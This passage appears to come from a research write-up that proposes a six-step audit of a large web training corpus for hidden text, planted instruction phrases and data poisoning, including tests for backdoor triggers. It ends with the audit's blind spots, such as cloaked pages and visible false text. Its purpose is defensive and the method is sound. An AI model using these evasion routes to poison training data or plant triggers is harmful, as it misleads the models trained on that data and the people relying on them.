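These methods could be combined into an audit of an open corpus of 3 billion documents, provided its makers kept each document's address and crawl date:

1. Before the audit begins, a colleague adds several hundred harmless test passages to private copies of the corpus and its archived pages. Some use odd characters, some use known phrases, and some are ordinary sentences hidden by a stylesheet. The share that the auditors recover gives an estimate of recall. Chen and colleagues tested their search for cloaked pages in a similar way.
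2. The auditors trace 10,000 random documents to their pages and open them in a browser, to measure how much of the corpus is hidden text and what it usually consists of.
3. A full scan looks for unusual characters, known instruction phrases in several languages, and odd strings that recur on unrelated sites. At the rate Khodayari and colleagues found, their English phrases alone would match about 50,000 documents. Opening all of those in a browser would take 20 browsers less than a day.
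4. The auditors open one page from each website and record the style rules that hide text. For the 24.8 million hosts in Khodayari and colleagues' sample, one server running Chrome at six pages a second would need 48 days, compared with more than six years for every page. A program then uses these rules to find hidden passages on the archived copies of the other pages.
5. A language model compares each hidden or suspicious passage with the visible part of its page, and people read the ones that contradict the page or have nothing to do with it.
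6. If a model trained on the corpus is available, the auditors try the recurring odd strings on it as possible triggers.

The fourth step matters most for data poisoning, because it is the only one likely to find a well-formed false sentence that nobody knew to search for. It would find both the bakery's August line and a hidden claim that the shop no longer sells rye bread. It would also return an enormous number of closed menus and folded answers. The second step would show how many to expect and whether a language model could check them at a reasonable cost.

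The audit would still have large blind spots. Visiting one page per site would miss styles used only on other pages. It would also miss text covered by another element, because whether text is covered depends on each page's layout. A site could send crawlers a special version and show the auditors' browser an innocent page, which they would catch only by comparing its words with the archived copy. Stylesheets may have changed since the crawl. The test passages would measure recall only for the tricks the colleague thought of.

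The audit would also miss text that was never hidden. A false sentence that is plainly visible on a page nobody visits reaches a model just as easily, and rendering the page in a browser would reveal nothing unusual. The Pravda network's articles are like this, and auditors would catch them only because researchers have already published lists of the sites.
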